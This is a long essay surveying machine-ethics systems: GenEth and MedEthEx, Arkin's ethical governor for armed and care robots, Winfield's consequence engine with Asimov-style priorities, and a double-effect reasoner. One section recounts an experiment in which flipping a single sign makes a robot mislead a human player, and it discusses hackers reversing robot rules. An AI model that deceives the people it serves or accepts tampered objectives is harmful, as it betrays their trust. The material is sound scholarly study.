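Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which ethicists and the system answer the same questions and the system passes if enough answers match. The test had 28 multiple-choice dilemmas in four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, took the test and agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

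That figure includes the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time, as one would expect. Without her, the agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the four outside ethicists range from 75% to 89%. Since a GenEth dilemma has two options, guessing would match an ethicist's answer about half the time.

The Andersons had also used about 60% of the questions to train the system. On those questions, the system was almost certain to reproduce its trainers' answers, so the test measured whether other ethicists shared them. The five ethicists were unanimous on 17 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with the system on the other 11. This is fairly good evidence that the training verdicts were not eccentric, but weaker evidence that the learned rules extend to new cases, because only about 11 of the questions were new.

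The ethicists disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. In 2006 the Andersons had chosen medicine partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than ethicists in other applied fields. In 2014 they responded to the disagreement by saying that people were less likely to use an autonomous system in such a sensitive area.

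They also thought that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would raise the score. It probably would, but it would also make it harder to see when an ethicist finds a different feature in a story. Such a disagreement shows that the system's description may be incomplete.

### Whether the programs discovered a principle

People supplied almost everything that went into MedEthEx's principle, although Anderson and Anderson describe their method as a way of discovering ethical principles. The duties came from Beauchamp and Childress, the team decided what each score meant, and the correct answers came from the project's ethicist and from *Deciding for Others*, a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The software found a short rule that fitted those answers. Other rules would have fitted them too, as Anderson and colleagues note, and the software chose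 this one because it was designed to constrain as few duties as possible.

The rule also resembles an earlier proposal by Buchanan and Brock that the more dangerous a patient's choice is, the stricter we should be in judging whether he is competent to make it. The program was trained partly on their intuitions, so it isn't surprising that it learned to challenge a doubtful refusal only when a lot is at stake.

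MedEthEx could still have discovered something even though people supplied the answers. A linguist can work out a rule of grammar entirely from speakers' judgements about which sentences sound right, even if the speakers could never have stated the rule. MedEthEx could have found a pattern in the ethicists' judgements in the same way. But that would be a discovery about what ethicists think. It would show what health workers ought to do only if the ethicists were right, and the learner has no way to check that.

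Anderson and colleagues compare their method to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for going back and forth between principles and judgements about cases. In Rawls's procedure, though, a person can revise either one, and may change her mind about a case if she finds a principle convincing enough. In MedEthEx the verdicts on cases stay fixed, and the program changes the rule when a new verdict conflicts with it.

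The Andersons also make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they argue that implementing a theory forces people to examine the details of applying it, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." Many ethicists would agree, for example, that harm matters more than lost benefit, but to train MedEthEx the Andersons had to be specific enough that a critic can say exactly where she disagrees. She might argue that the health worker should also try again when the loss of benefit is moderate.

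### The case for keeping to what ethicists agree on

The Andersons openly rely on expert judgement and treat it as a safeguard. They believe machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. Their website lists establishing consensus as the first step, before extracting duties from cases or putting a principle into a machine. They expect this restriction to still allow machines to make many decisions, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. In unsettled cases, an adviser like MedEthEx can leave the decision to the user.

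Tolmeijer and colleagues object that a machine doesn't avoid the moral problem by not acting, since the decision not to act also has a moral dimension. A ban on autonomous action also gives up any good the machine would have done (self-driving cars, for example, might prevent accidents), and it removes a reason to work on the disagreement.

This objection is more serious when nobody else is there to decide. If MedEthEx gives no answer, the nurse is no worse off than she was without it. But suppose EthEl is alone with a sleeping patient at the time of a late dose, and ethicists disagree about whether to wake him. The robot will either wake him or let him sleep. Having it call a nurse whenever ethicists disagree seems sensible, but its designers would still be deciding that the patient should wait for her.

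Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the engineers' old ban on competitive bidding showed. Anderson and colleagues note that respect for autonomy became a principle of medical ethics as part of a recent shift away from paternalism. If they had collected their verdicts from doctors a few generations earlier, the program might have learned to press the man with the religious objection to take his antibiotic. If they had asked the public, as the Moral Machine experiment did, the program would have learned the public's errors instead. Still, using only verdicts that experts agree on protects patients from a single designer's peculiar views, which matters because the machine may make the same decision thousands of times.

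It gives less protection when people apply the rule. Ethicists may all agree that a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal, but two nurses on the same ward can still disagree about whether a particular patient has made one.

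## How the ethical governor blocks forbidden actions

The Andersons needed ethicists to agree on verdicts before their programs could learn a rule, but governments and armies have already written many of the rules that armed robots would have to follow. The laws of war limit what any army may attack, and commanders add rules of engagement for each mission, which state where and when troops may or must use force. Starting in 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed software to make a robot comply with both.

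Ronald Arkin called the part of the robot's software that enforces compliance the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The robot's ordinary control software picks targets and decides to attack, and the governor only checks that decision before it reaches the weapons.

### What has to be true before the robot may fire

People first translate each law or order into a constraint, which consists of a logical formula, a plain-language explanation and a label that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. Under the formula for the ban on attacking cultural property, for example, the prohibition applies if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The design stores the laws of war separately from the mission's rules of engagement and requires special two-key permission to change them.

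A separate component turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence reports into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The governor compares these statements with the constraints and lets the robot use lethal force only under this condition:

no prohibition applies, **and** at least one obligation applies, **and** there is a way to attack that keeps collateral damage within the permitted limit

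The governor permits an attack only if nothing forbids it and some rule of engagement requires it. An obligation can never override a prohibition, so the governor doesn't have to decide which of two conflicting duties matters more, a problem Ross left to intuition. An obligation doesn't make the robot fire if its control software hasn't proposed an attack, so in practice it works as a second condition for permission.

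### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in a simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where its orders allow attacks. A hospital is just west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a stationary taxi is to the south. The control software proposes an attack because the developers set it to propose one for every enemy target it identified.

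No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and a rule of engagement requires the aircraft to attack enemy convoys, so the governor moves on to collateral damage. It starts with the bomb, the weapon most likely to destroy the target. (The developers made up all the weapon figures for the demonstration, including a 90% chance that a bomb would stop a small convoy and a 20% chance that a missile would.) For each position from which the aircraft could release the bomb and destroy the convoy, the governor checks the prohibitions again, because a bomb aimed at the convoy could still damage the hospital. It then estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest total.

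The acceptable amount of damage depends on the target's military necessity, which the governor receives as a number from 1 to 5. It permits no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. These limits were hypothetical too. In this scenario, the governor finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither building. It permits the attack, even though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

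The search minimises harm only among the release positions for one weapon, and it tries a less effective weapon only if the best of those positions is still too harmful. Once the governor had found an acceptable release position for the bomb, it did not need to calculate what a missile would do. By the developers' figures, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and a bomb within 2,000, so a missile might have spared the taxi, but it would probably have failed to stop the convoy. A commander would have to decide whether stopping the convoy justified the greater risk to the people in the taxi, but in the prototype the order of the search determines the choice.

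In another scenario, enemy soldiers gather in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. It also reports which constraint the attack violated, so the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

### What the simulations left out

The simulated aircraft starts with the information that the convoy belongs to the enemy. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the case studies supply such information because Arkin's team assumed that a robot would be able to identify targets accurately in real combat.

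If an enemy is wounded or has surrendered, the governor's procedure reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. But something else has to recognise that he has surrendered. The design also makes the robot hold its fire if its certainty about a target falls below a threshold set for the mission, which helps only if the certainty is well founded. If the perception software is wrongly 95% sure that a farmer's shovel is a rifle, a threshold of 90% won't make the robot hold its fire.

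In his 2007 report, whose conclusion Schneier (2008) quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He used the same words in 2010, when he still listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". It is unclear whether the US military ever planned to use the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback".

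### Whether constraints can contain the judgement

Two principles in the laws of war are especially hard to turn into constraints. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) considers both fundamentally difficult to assess and argues that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

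The prototype seems to do exactly that for the convoy. But someone had already rated the convoy's military necessity and decided how much harm each rating would justify, and those are the judgements that proportionality calls for. The governor looked up the answer in a table. (Programs for the doctrine of double effect also treat proportionality as a formal condition.)

The funeral shows the same difficulty with distinction. The governor reached a decent result because of where the soldiers were standing. If they had held the funeral in an open field, the prohibition on attacking cultural property would not have applied, and protecting the civilian mourners would have depended on the perception software detecting them. A human observer might hold back simply because she could see it was a funeral.

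Critics can also object that filtering actions through constraints isn't ethical reasoning. The governor has no representation of why hospitals deserve protection. If its programmers had replaced "hospital" with "car park" throughout, it would have protected car parks just as strictly. Nallur adds the practical objection that designers of rule-based systems have to decide in advance which rules to include, so the systems cope badly with situations nobody anticipated.

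Dennis and Fisher nevertheless count the governor as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it reasons with ethical concepts and can justify its decisions. That seems generous, since Moor also required competence in a variety of situations. But the governor may not need to be an ethical reasoner to be useful. Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". He is right about a hospital marked on a map, where someone has already made the moral judgment and the robot only has to comply. His remark is much less convincing for proportionality, where the law leaves that judgment to whoever plans the attack.

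### Human soldiers as the standard

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that armed robots could behave better than human soldiers do, though he doesn't think they will ever behave perfectly. He argues that this improvement would save civilians even if the robots still made mistakes.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Mistreatment was nearly twice as common among soldiers with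 high levels of anger.

Robots need not share these failings. Arkin's main point is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It also doesn't get angry or frightened. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and a robot need not make that mistake. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some believe this mistake was part of the reason.

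The standard is reasonable. If a robot killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, its failure to understand why civilians matter would be a weak reason to send the soldiers instead. But Arkin has survey figures only for how often soldiers behaved badly, not for how often a robot with a governor would attack the wrong people. Many of the soldiers' offences came from anger or contempt, while a robot's would come mostly from misreading what it saw. A robot that never takes revenge could still kill more civilians than soldiers do if it often mistook farmers for fighters.

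Remotely controlled aircraft could also replace soldiers, instead of autonomous robots. Their pilots are in no danger either, and can also wait before firing. Arkin replies that people have misused such aircraft too, and that distance makes killing easier because the operator can avoid thinking of the victims as human beings. That is a good reason to put a governor between the pilot and the weapon, but not much of a reason to remove the pilot, who might notice that the targets are at a funeral.

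Some of the worst violations of the laws of war are policies. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. He says, correctly, that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a robot would carry out such a policy if the people in charge of its constraints wrote it in, whereas some soldiers would refuse. Two-key permission makes it harder to change the stored laws of war, but it can't prevent the change if both people with keys support the policy.

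### A governor for patients and their carers

Arkin's laboratory later adapted the governor for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. The disease can weaken control of the facial muscles and leave the face blank, so carers may misread how the patient feels, which harms their relationship. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), Shim and Arkin describe their design for a robot that attends sessions between patients and carers and intervenes if someone's dignity or safety is at risk.

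The military governor only had to permit or suppress an attack. The new governor has to choose something for the robot to say or do, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules. The rules consist of four prohibitions and two obligations.

| Rule | What sets it off | One possible response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its average volume for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
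| No foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | As above |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, except to say things like "uh-huh" | As above |
| No withdrawing | The patient is silent for longer than a set time | A joke, or asking whether the patient feels bad |
| Stay for the session | The seat sensor registers nobody for a set time | Asking the patient to come back |
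| Keep people safe | The situation matches a risk that people entered beforehand | Asking both people to stop |

If several rules apply at once, the robot follows a priority order based on expert advice, with safety first. It also records which responses have failed and doesn't repeat them.

Five of the six rules apply to the patient's behavior, although the problem Shim and Arkin set out to solve was largely that carers misread patients. A carer could shout at a patient without triggering the rule against yelling. This bias probably came from Shim and Arkin's sources. They took the anger rules from general guidance on handling anger and from a substance abuse treatment manual that advises staff on managing difficult patients. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the design warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised it in response to the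 review.

In 2017 Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed it intervening in simulated sessions. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports that the simulations confirmed the robot intervened at the right time and in the right manner, and that the interviews produced feedback for improving its rules and behaviour. The interviews give some evidence of how acceptable older people find such a robot. But the interviewees only watched other people in staged sessions, so their answers couldn't show whether the robot protects a patient's dignity or what it is like to have a machine tell you to calm down.

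*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) addresses the imbalance between carer and patient through rules that treat the carer as more powerful. In the model, the robot watches for a carer who looks away or raises her voice, and responds by encouraging empathy. Pettinati and Arkin were still setting up a study to validate the model at publication.

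Shim and Arkin's rules were explicit and drawn from published guidance, but they still mostly had the governor monitor the wrong person. A governor can't detect this kind of error because it has no standard apart from the rules it enforces. Later researchers have tried to supply one. For example, a governor for a robot in an assisted-living home compares unusual situations with stored expert knowledge and can contest its own rules when they give a bad result. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots could reconcile ethical frameworks that recommend different actions. The original governor avoided this problem by always putting prohibitions first.

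## How the consequence engine simulates actions to prevent harm

Arkin's original governor can stop a robot from causing harm, but it can't make the robot prevent harm that would happen anyway. A robot that stands still while someone walks into a pit violates none of the governor's prohibitions. Isaac Asimov covered this case in the first of his three laws, which forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and his colleagues built a robot that predicts such harm and tries to prevent it.

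Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part that makes the predictions a consequence engine. It is a simulator with a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving nearby. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each possible next action and predicts what would happen to everyone. The robot's ordinary controller can drive it without the engine, but then the consequences of its actions aren't checked beforehand.

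### One decision beside a hole

Suppose a robot and a woman are both heading towards a hole in the ground, and the robot has four possible next actions. The engine simulates each one and scores the danger to the robot and to the woman, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision gets 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | What the engine predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
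| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

The robot then chooses an action that is safe for itself if the woman is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for her. Her scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes right and bumps into her.

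If she were too far away to reach, all four of her scores would be 10. The rule would treat her as equally safe in every case, even though she was doomed, and the robot would protect itself. That is sensible, because it can't help her. But whenever her scores differ, the danger to the robot doesn't count, so it would drive into the hole just to reduce her danger from 4 to 3.

Dennis and Slavkovik describe the engine as a combination of utilitarianism and Asimov's laws. Its two-part rule gives people a priority they would not have if the robot simply added up the scores. In the table, both methods favour the collision, which totals 8 against 10 for standing still. But if the designers had scored a collision as 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let the woman fall, while one following the two-part rule would still save her.

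### Three trials with small robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, which are small mobile robots. One had the engine, and others without it stood in for people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The stand-ins couldn't detect it, but they swerved away from anything close, so the robot with the engine could save one by getting in its way.

The team replaced the four actions with a grid of 30 points the robot could move to. They replaced the table with a formula that scores points higher the closer they are to the robot's goal and penalises routes through the hole. When the engine predicts danger to another robot, a stronger term in the formula favours points near that robot. The simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in the half second between decisions, enough to follow 30 actions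 for 10 seconds each.

In the first trial, the robot was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, one stand-in headed straight for the hole, and the robot diverted it in every run, then continued to its own goal. Winfield and colleagues don't say how many runs they did in either trial, so it is hard to judge how reliable these results are.

The third trial had two stand-ins, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, breaks down the 33 runs:

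| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had time to save at least one of them, but in 14 runs it saved neither. The engine chooses again every half second from the current positions and keeps no record of its previous choice. When two stand-ins are in equal danger, the two rescues score almost the same, and a small change in anyone's position can reverse their order. The robot starts towards one stand-in, then turns towards the other too late to save either. The successes were largely due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same time or place, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one stand-in first, and the robot reached it before the danger to the other could affect its choice.

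The engine's lack of memory is useful when only one person is in danger, because the engine corrects its errors at each update, but it was disastrous when two people were in danger.

Winfield and his colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between the stand-ins, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults, but a poor one for leaving out a rule that the robot stick with a rescue once it has started, since hardly any ethicist would prefer two deaths to one. A reader commenting on Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had already dealt with the problem in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two equally bad outcomes picks one at random and keeps to it.

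### What the formal verification proved

Thirty-three runs can't cover every situation a robot might meet, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. Model checking software explores every possible run of a modelled system to verify that a stated property holds in all of them.

Their model checker works on Java programs, so they rebuilt the engine in Java. They also replaced the scoring formula with an explicit order of priority. The new engine first selects the actions with the least bad outcomes for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the least bad outcomes for the robot. They changed the arena to a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

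Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because it sometimes lies between the robot and the person the robot would have to reach. They did prove that a human never falls in if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her.

In this model, one human is always safe and the other falls into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The outcomes differ because the robot's first move always takes it to the same far corner, which leaves the hole between it and the second human. The grid is much cruder than the arena, so we can't use these probabilities to estimate how often the e-pucks would succeed.

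Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by testing the engine without any particular world. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. The model checker covered all 16 combinations for each action, or 65,536 for all four together. It confirmed that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action.

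The proof covers only what the engine does with its predictions. If the tracking system loses track of the woman near the hole, every action appears equally safe for her, so the robot continues to its goal and she falls in. The theorem still holds in this case because the engine never predicted the fall.

The proof also can't show that the priorities are right. If the designers had ranked the robot's safety above the human's, the same method could have proved that the robot never risks itself for a human. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that someone else must settle the priorities before the engine can use them.

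The proof does rule out a mismatch between the priorities the designers intended and the ones the program follows. Such a mismatch could easily arise in the e-pucks' scoring formula, where a badly chosen weight could make reaching the goal count for more than a rescue. But the team verified the Java version, not the software that ran the e-pucks.

### Asimov's laws on two humanoid robots

The e-puck rule resembles Asimov's first law, which protects people, and his third, which requires a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other laws. It leaves out the second, which requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) implemented all three laws on a Nao, the kind of humanoid robot the Andersons had used for medication reminders.

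A second Nao stood in for the human. The arena had two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. Before a trial, the stand-in could give a spoken order to go to A or B.

About once a second, the robot's software estimates which table the stand-in is walking to from the direction its head is facing. It then considers up to five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points along the stand-in's predicted path. For each destination it simulates where both of them would end up, assuming that they walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other. It converts the final distance from the dangerous table, *d* metres, into a safety level between 0 and 1:

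safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The safety score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and almost 1 at a metre. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, meaning she would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the program scores the option by her safety alone. Otherwise it considers the robot's safety and whether the robot is following an order, and gives more weight to following the order.

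Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to test the order of the laws. They changed only the starting goals, the commands given and which table was dangerous.

| Situation | What the robot did | Priority tested |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is the dangerous table, and the human stands still | Went to the safe table | It protects itself when nothing else is at stake |
| The same, but the human orders it to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table | Obedience over its own safety |
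| The human walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked her path, going closer to the danger than she did | Her safety over its own |
| The same, but she has ordered it to the other table | Blocked her path, then carried out the order | Her safety over obedience |

The robot followed Asimov's order of priority each time, but with a very simplified version of each law. Harm means being near one table, and an order is one of two sentences. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws as a demonstration because, unlike utilitarianism, the laws deal specifically with how robots should treat people. They don't defend them as good ethics. The second experiment shows one reason to look for something better. The robot walked into danger because someone told it to, and the program had no way to account for whether the order had a purpose.

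This version also partly remedies wavering. The program imposes a new destination only if its score is at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so small fluctuations no longer make the robot switch. But the experiments had only one human. If two people were in equal danger from the start, neither rescue would lead by 0.2, and the robot might carry on to its original goal.

### How one line of code turned the robot against the player

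The same architecture can serve other purposes. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, adapted it for a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor replaced the cups. The robot had information about which was correct, but the stand-in for the human didn't. The robot could do nothing, go to either position, or point to either one, and it predicted that the human would go wherever it pointed.

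The program predicted how far the human and the robot would each end up from the wrong position, and turned these distances into desirability scores with the same formula as before. One line of code determined which score the robot would maximise.

| Version | What it maximises | If the human starts towards the correct position | If the human starts towards the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct one |
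| Competitive | Its own score | Goes there and blocks her | Goes to the correct one and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

For example, suppose the human is heading for the correct position. If the robot does nothing, her score will be close to 1. If it points to the wrong position, she will go there and her score will be about 0.08. Both the ethical and the aggressive robot predict these scores. The ethical robot does nothing because 1 is greater than 0.08. The aggressive robot negates the scores, so it points to the wrong position because −0.08 is greater than −1.

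Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is "hardly surprising", since a program that can predict what helps someone can also predict what hurts them. They conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A manufacturer might exploit its customers, a user or engineer might choose bad settings, or a hacker might reverse the rules for a whole fleet. Encryption and checking a robot's rules against a secure server would help, but Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that either would stop a determined attacker.

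Leaving out the ethical rules may not make such a car much safer. To avoid pedestrians, it still has to predict where they will walk, and a hacker who rewrote its software could use those predictions to hit them. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that this would be much harder in a robot without explicit ethics, because an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules that are easy to change. That is plausible for their robot, where the attacker would only have to add a minus sign. But they didn't test whether a robot without explicit ethics is harder to attack.

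The experiment gives stronger support to the narrower claim that nearly all of the robot's software is morally neutral, and that people decide whether it helps or harms when they choose what it maximises. Better simulation wouldn't change that, and it would make the aggressive robot more effective too.

### Whether the robot makes an ethical decision

Some critics doubt that the helpful version should be called ethical either. In *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) examined the publicity about an experiment with a robot and a hole. They argue that an ethical decision must be part of a process by which an agent develops ethical expertise, and that it was misleading to suggest the robot was making one. The e-puck clearly doesn't meet this condition, since it retains each choice for less than half a second.

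In *Machine Ethics*, an editorial for a journal's special issue, Winfield and three co-authors reply to those who say that such robots are merely very safe. If you stop a child who is looking at her phone from walking into a hole, they argue, you keep her safe, but you also do something morally good because you act out of care for her. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions.

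This reply would also apply to a fence around the hole, which embodies someone's good intentions, yet nobody calls a fence an ethical agent. The engine differs from a fence because it compares what would happen to a person under several actions and chooses accordingly. A moral philosopher quoted in the editorial modestly describes the robot as "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". Nearly every moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so this claim doesn't depend on consequentialism being true.

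### The limits of ten seconds and thirty actions

Even when assessing consequences, the engine accounts for few kinds of harm. The e-puck's designers considered falls and collisions, and gave every low-speed collision the same score. The editorial notes that a frail old person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence also changes the situation. A low-speed collision that keeps a healthy adult from falling into a hole could break a frail patient's hip. A designer could add a separate score for frail people, but the robot would then have to recognise them.

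The engine also cannot take into account what people have chosen. A firefighter who walks towards a fire is in danger, so a robot following the Nao's rules would block her path. If she ordered it out of the way, it would disobey, because it ranks her safety above her orders. On the nurse's ward, a robot with the same priority would override any patient whose refusal might harm him.

The engine also looks only ten seconds ahead, which is long enough for an e-puck to travel about a metre but far too short to predict the effects of a missed dose. Dennis and colleagues point out that the engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will leave the robot with only bad options later. The e-puck's 30 actions are all movements to nearby points, so it can't shout a warning, which most people would try first.

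In the experiments, the team supplied much of the knowledge the engine needs. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, and the team told the e-puck where the hole was. The simulator's model of the arena was fixed in advance, so if a second hole had opened, the engine would have sent the robot across it.

Predicting what people will do is harder than mapping holes. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a related experiment in which a robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five moving robots that avoided obstacles. The engine modelled each of them as continuing in the same direction unless something was in the way. According to Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots*, the engine cut the danger ratio, a measure of how often another robot came too close, from about 20% to zero.

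But the five other robots weren't predicting what the first would do. When Winfield had two robots with consequence engines approach each other, they passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and they turned into each other's path, as people sometimes do on a pavement. They recovered and passed safely. Beside a hole there may be no time to recover, and a person who sees a robot rushing at her might jump the wrong way.

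## How programs for the doctrine of double effect judge side effects

The consequence engine scores how much harm each action would do, and the score is the same whether the harm is a side effect or a means to the goal. Many people think that difference matters morally. On the nurse's ward, a doctor might give a dying man enough morphine to stop his pain, knowing that it could shorten his life. She might instead give him a fatal dose so that his death ends the pain. He may die the same night either way, but his death is the means of relief only in the second case.

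The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, can permit the first dose but forbids the second. It allows an action with a harmful effect if the action meets five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. The good it does outweighs the harm by enough.
3. The agent intends a good effect.
4. The agent does not intend any bad effect.
5. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

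In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present a program that checks these conditions. They chose the doctrine partly because a large psychological study had found that people's choices in moral dilemmas fit it, whatever their backgrounds or ethical views. The program leaves out a sixth condition they list, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because checking it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

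### The conditions in symbols

The program uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, a formal language for reasoning about events over time, what agents know and intend, and what they ought to do. Other researchers had already programmed the doctrine in simpler logics, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that these produce errors about mental states. For example, a detective may know that the owner of the knife is the killer without knowing that Moe owns it. Ordinary logic can let a program replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that she knows Moe is the killer, but the calculus prevents that substitution.

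In the formulas below, an agent *a* considers an action α at time *t* in a situation σ, and the program looks ahead to a time *H*. Γ is the set of background statements that the programmers supply. Γ ⊢ X means the program can prove X from those statements, Γ ⊬ X means it can't, and ¬ means "not". An effect *f* is a state of the world, such as someone being dead, and μ(*f*, *y*) is its utility at time *y*. Good effects (*g*) have positive utility and bad effects (*b*) have negative utility. O stands for "ought", I for "intends" and ▷ for "is a means to".

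| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)) |
| The net benefit is above a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ (sum of μ(*f*, *y*) for every effect that α starts, minus the same sum for every effect that α ends, over all times *y* after *t* up to *H*) > γ |
| The agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*g*, *y*)) for at least one *g* |
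| The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*b*, *y*)) for every *b* |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(*b*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂)) for every *b* and *g* |

The full version also counts ending a bad state as a good effect, and ending a good state as a bad one. (The first formula in the published paper has an extra "not" before the O. This appears to be a slip, because it doesn't match the paper's own wording.)

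To test whether one effect is a means to a later one, the program deletes every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in the first effect. If the later effect no longer happens, the first was a means to it. For example, if someone breaks a window with a stone, deleting the statements that mention the stone leaves the window unbroken, so throwing the stone was a means to breaking the window.

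### The switch and the bridge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the program on two trolley cases, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s. In both, a runaway trolley is heading towards two people who can't get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push a man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die.

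Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. If we count each death once, the conditions come out like this:

| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden | Met | Met |
| Enough net benefit | Met: 2 − 1 = 1 | Met: 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Intends a good effect | Met: saving the two | Met: saving the two |
| Intends no bad effect | Met | Met |
| No harm as a means | Met: without the man, the trolley still turns away from the two | Not met: without the man, nothing stops the trolley |

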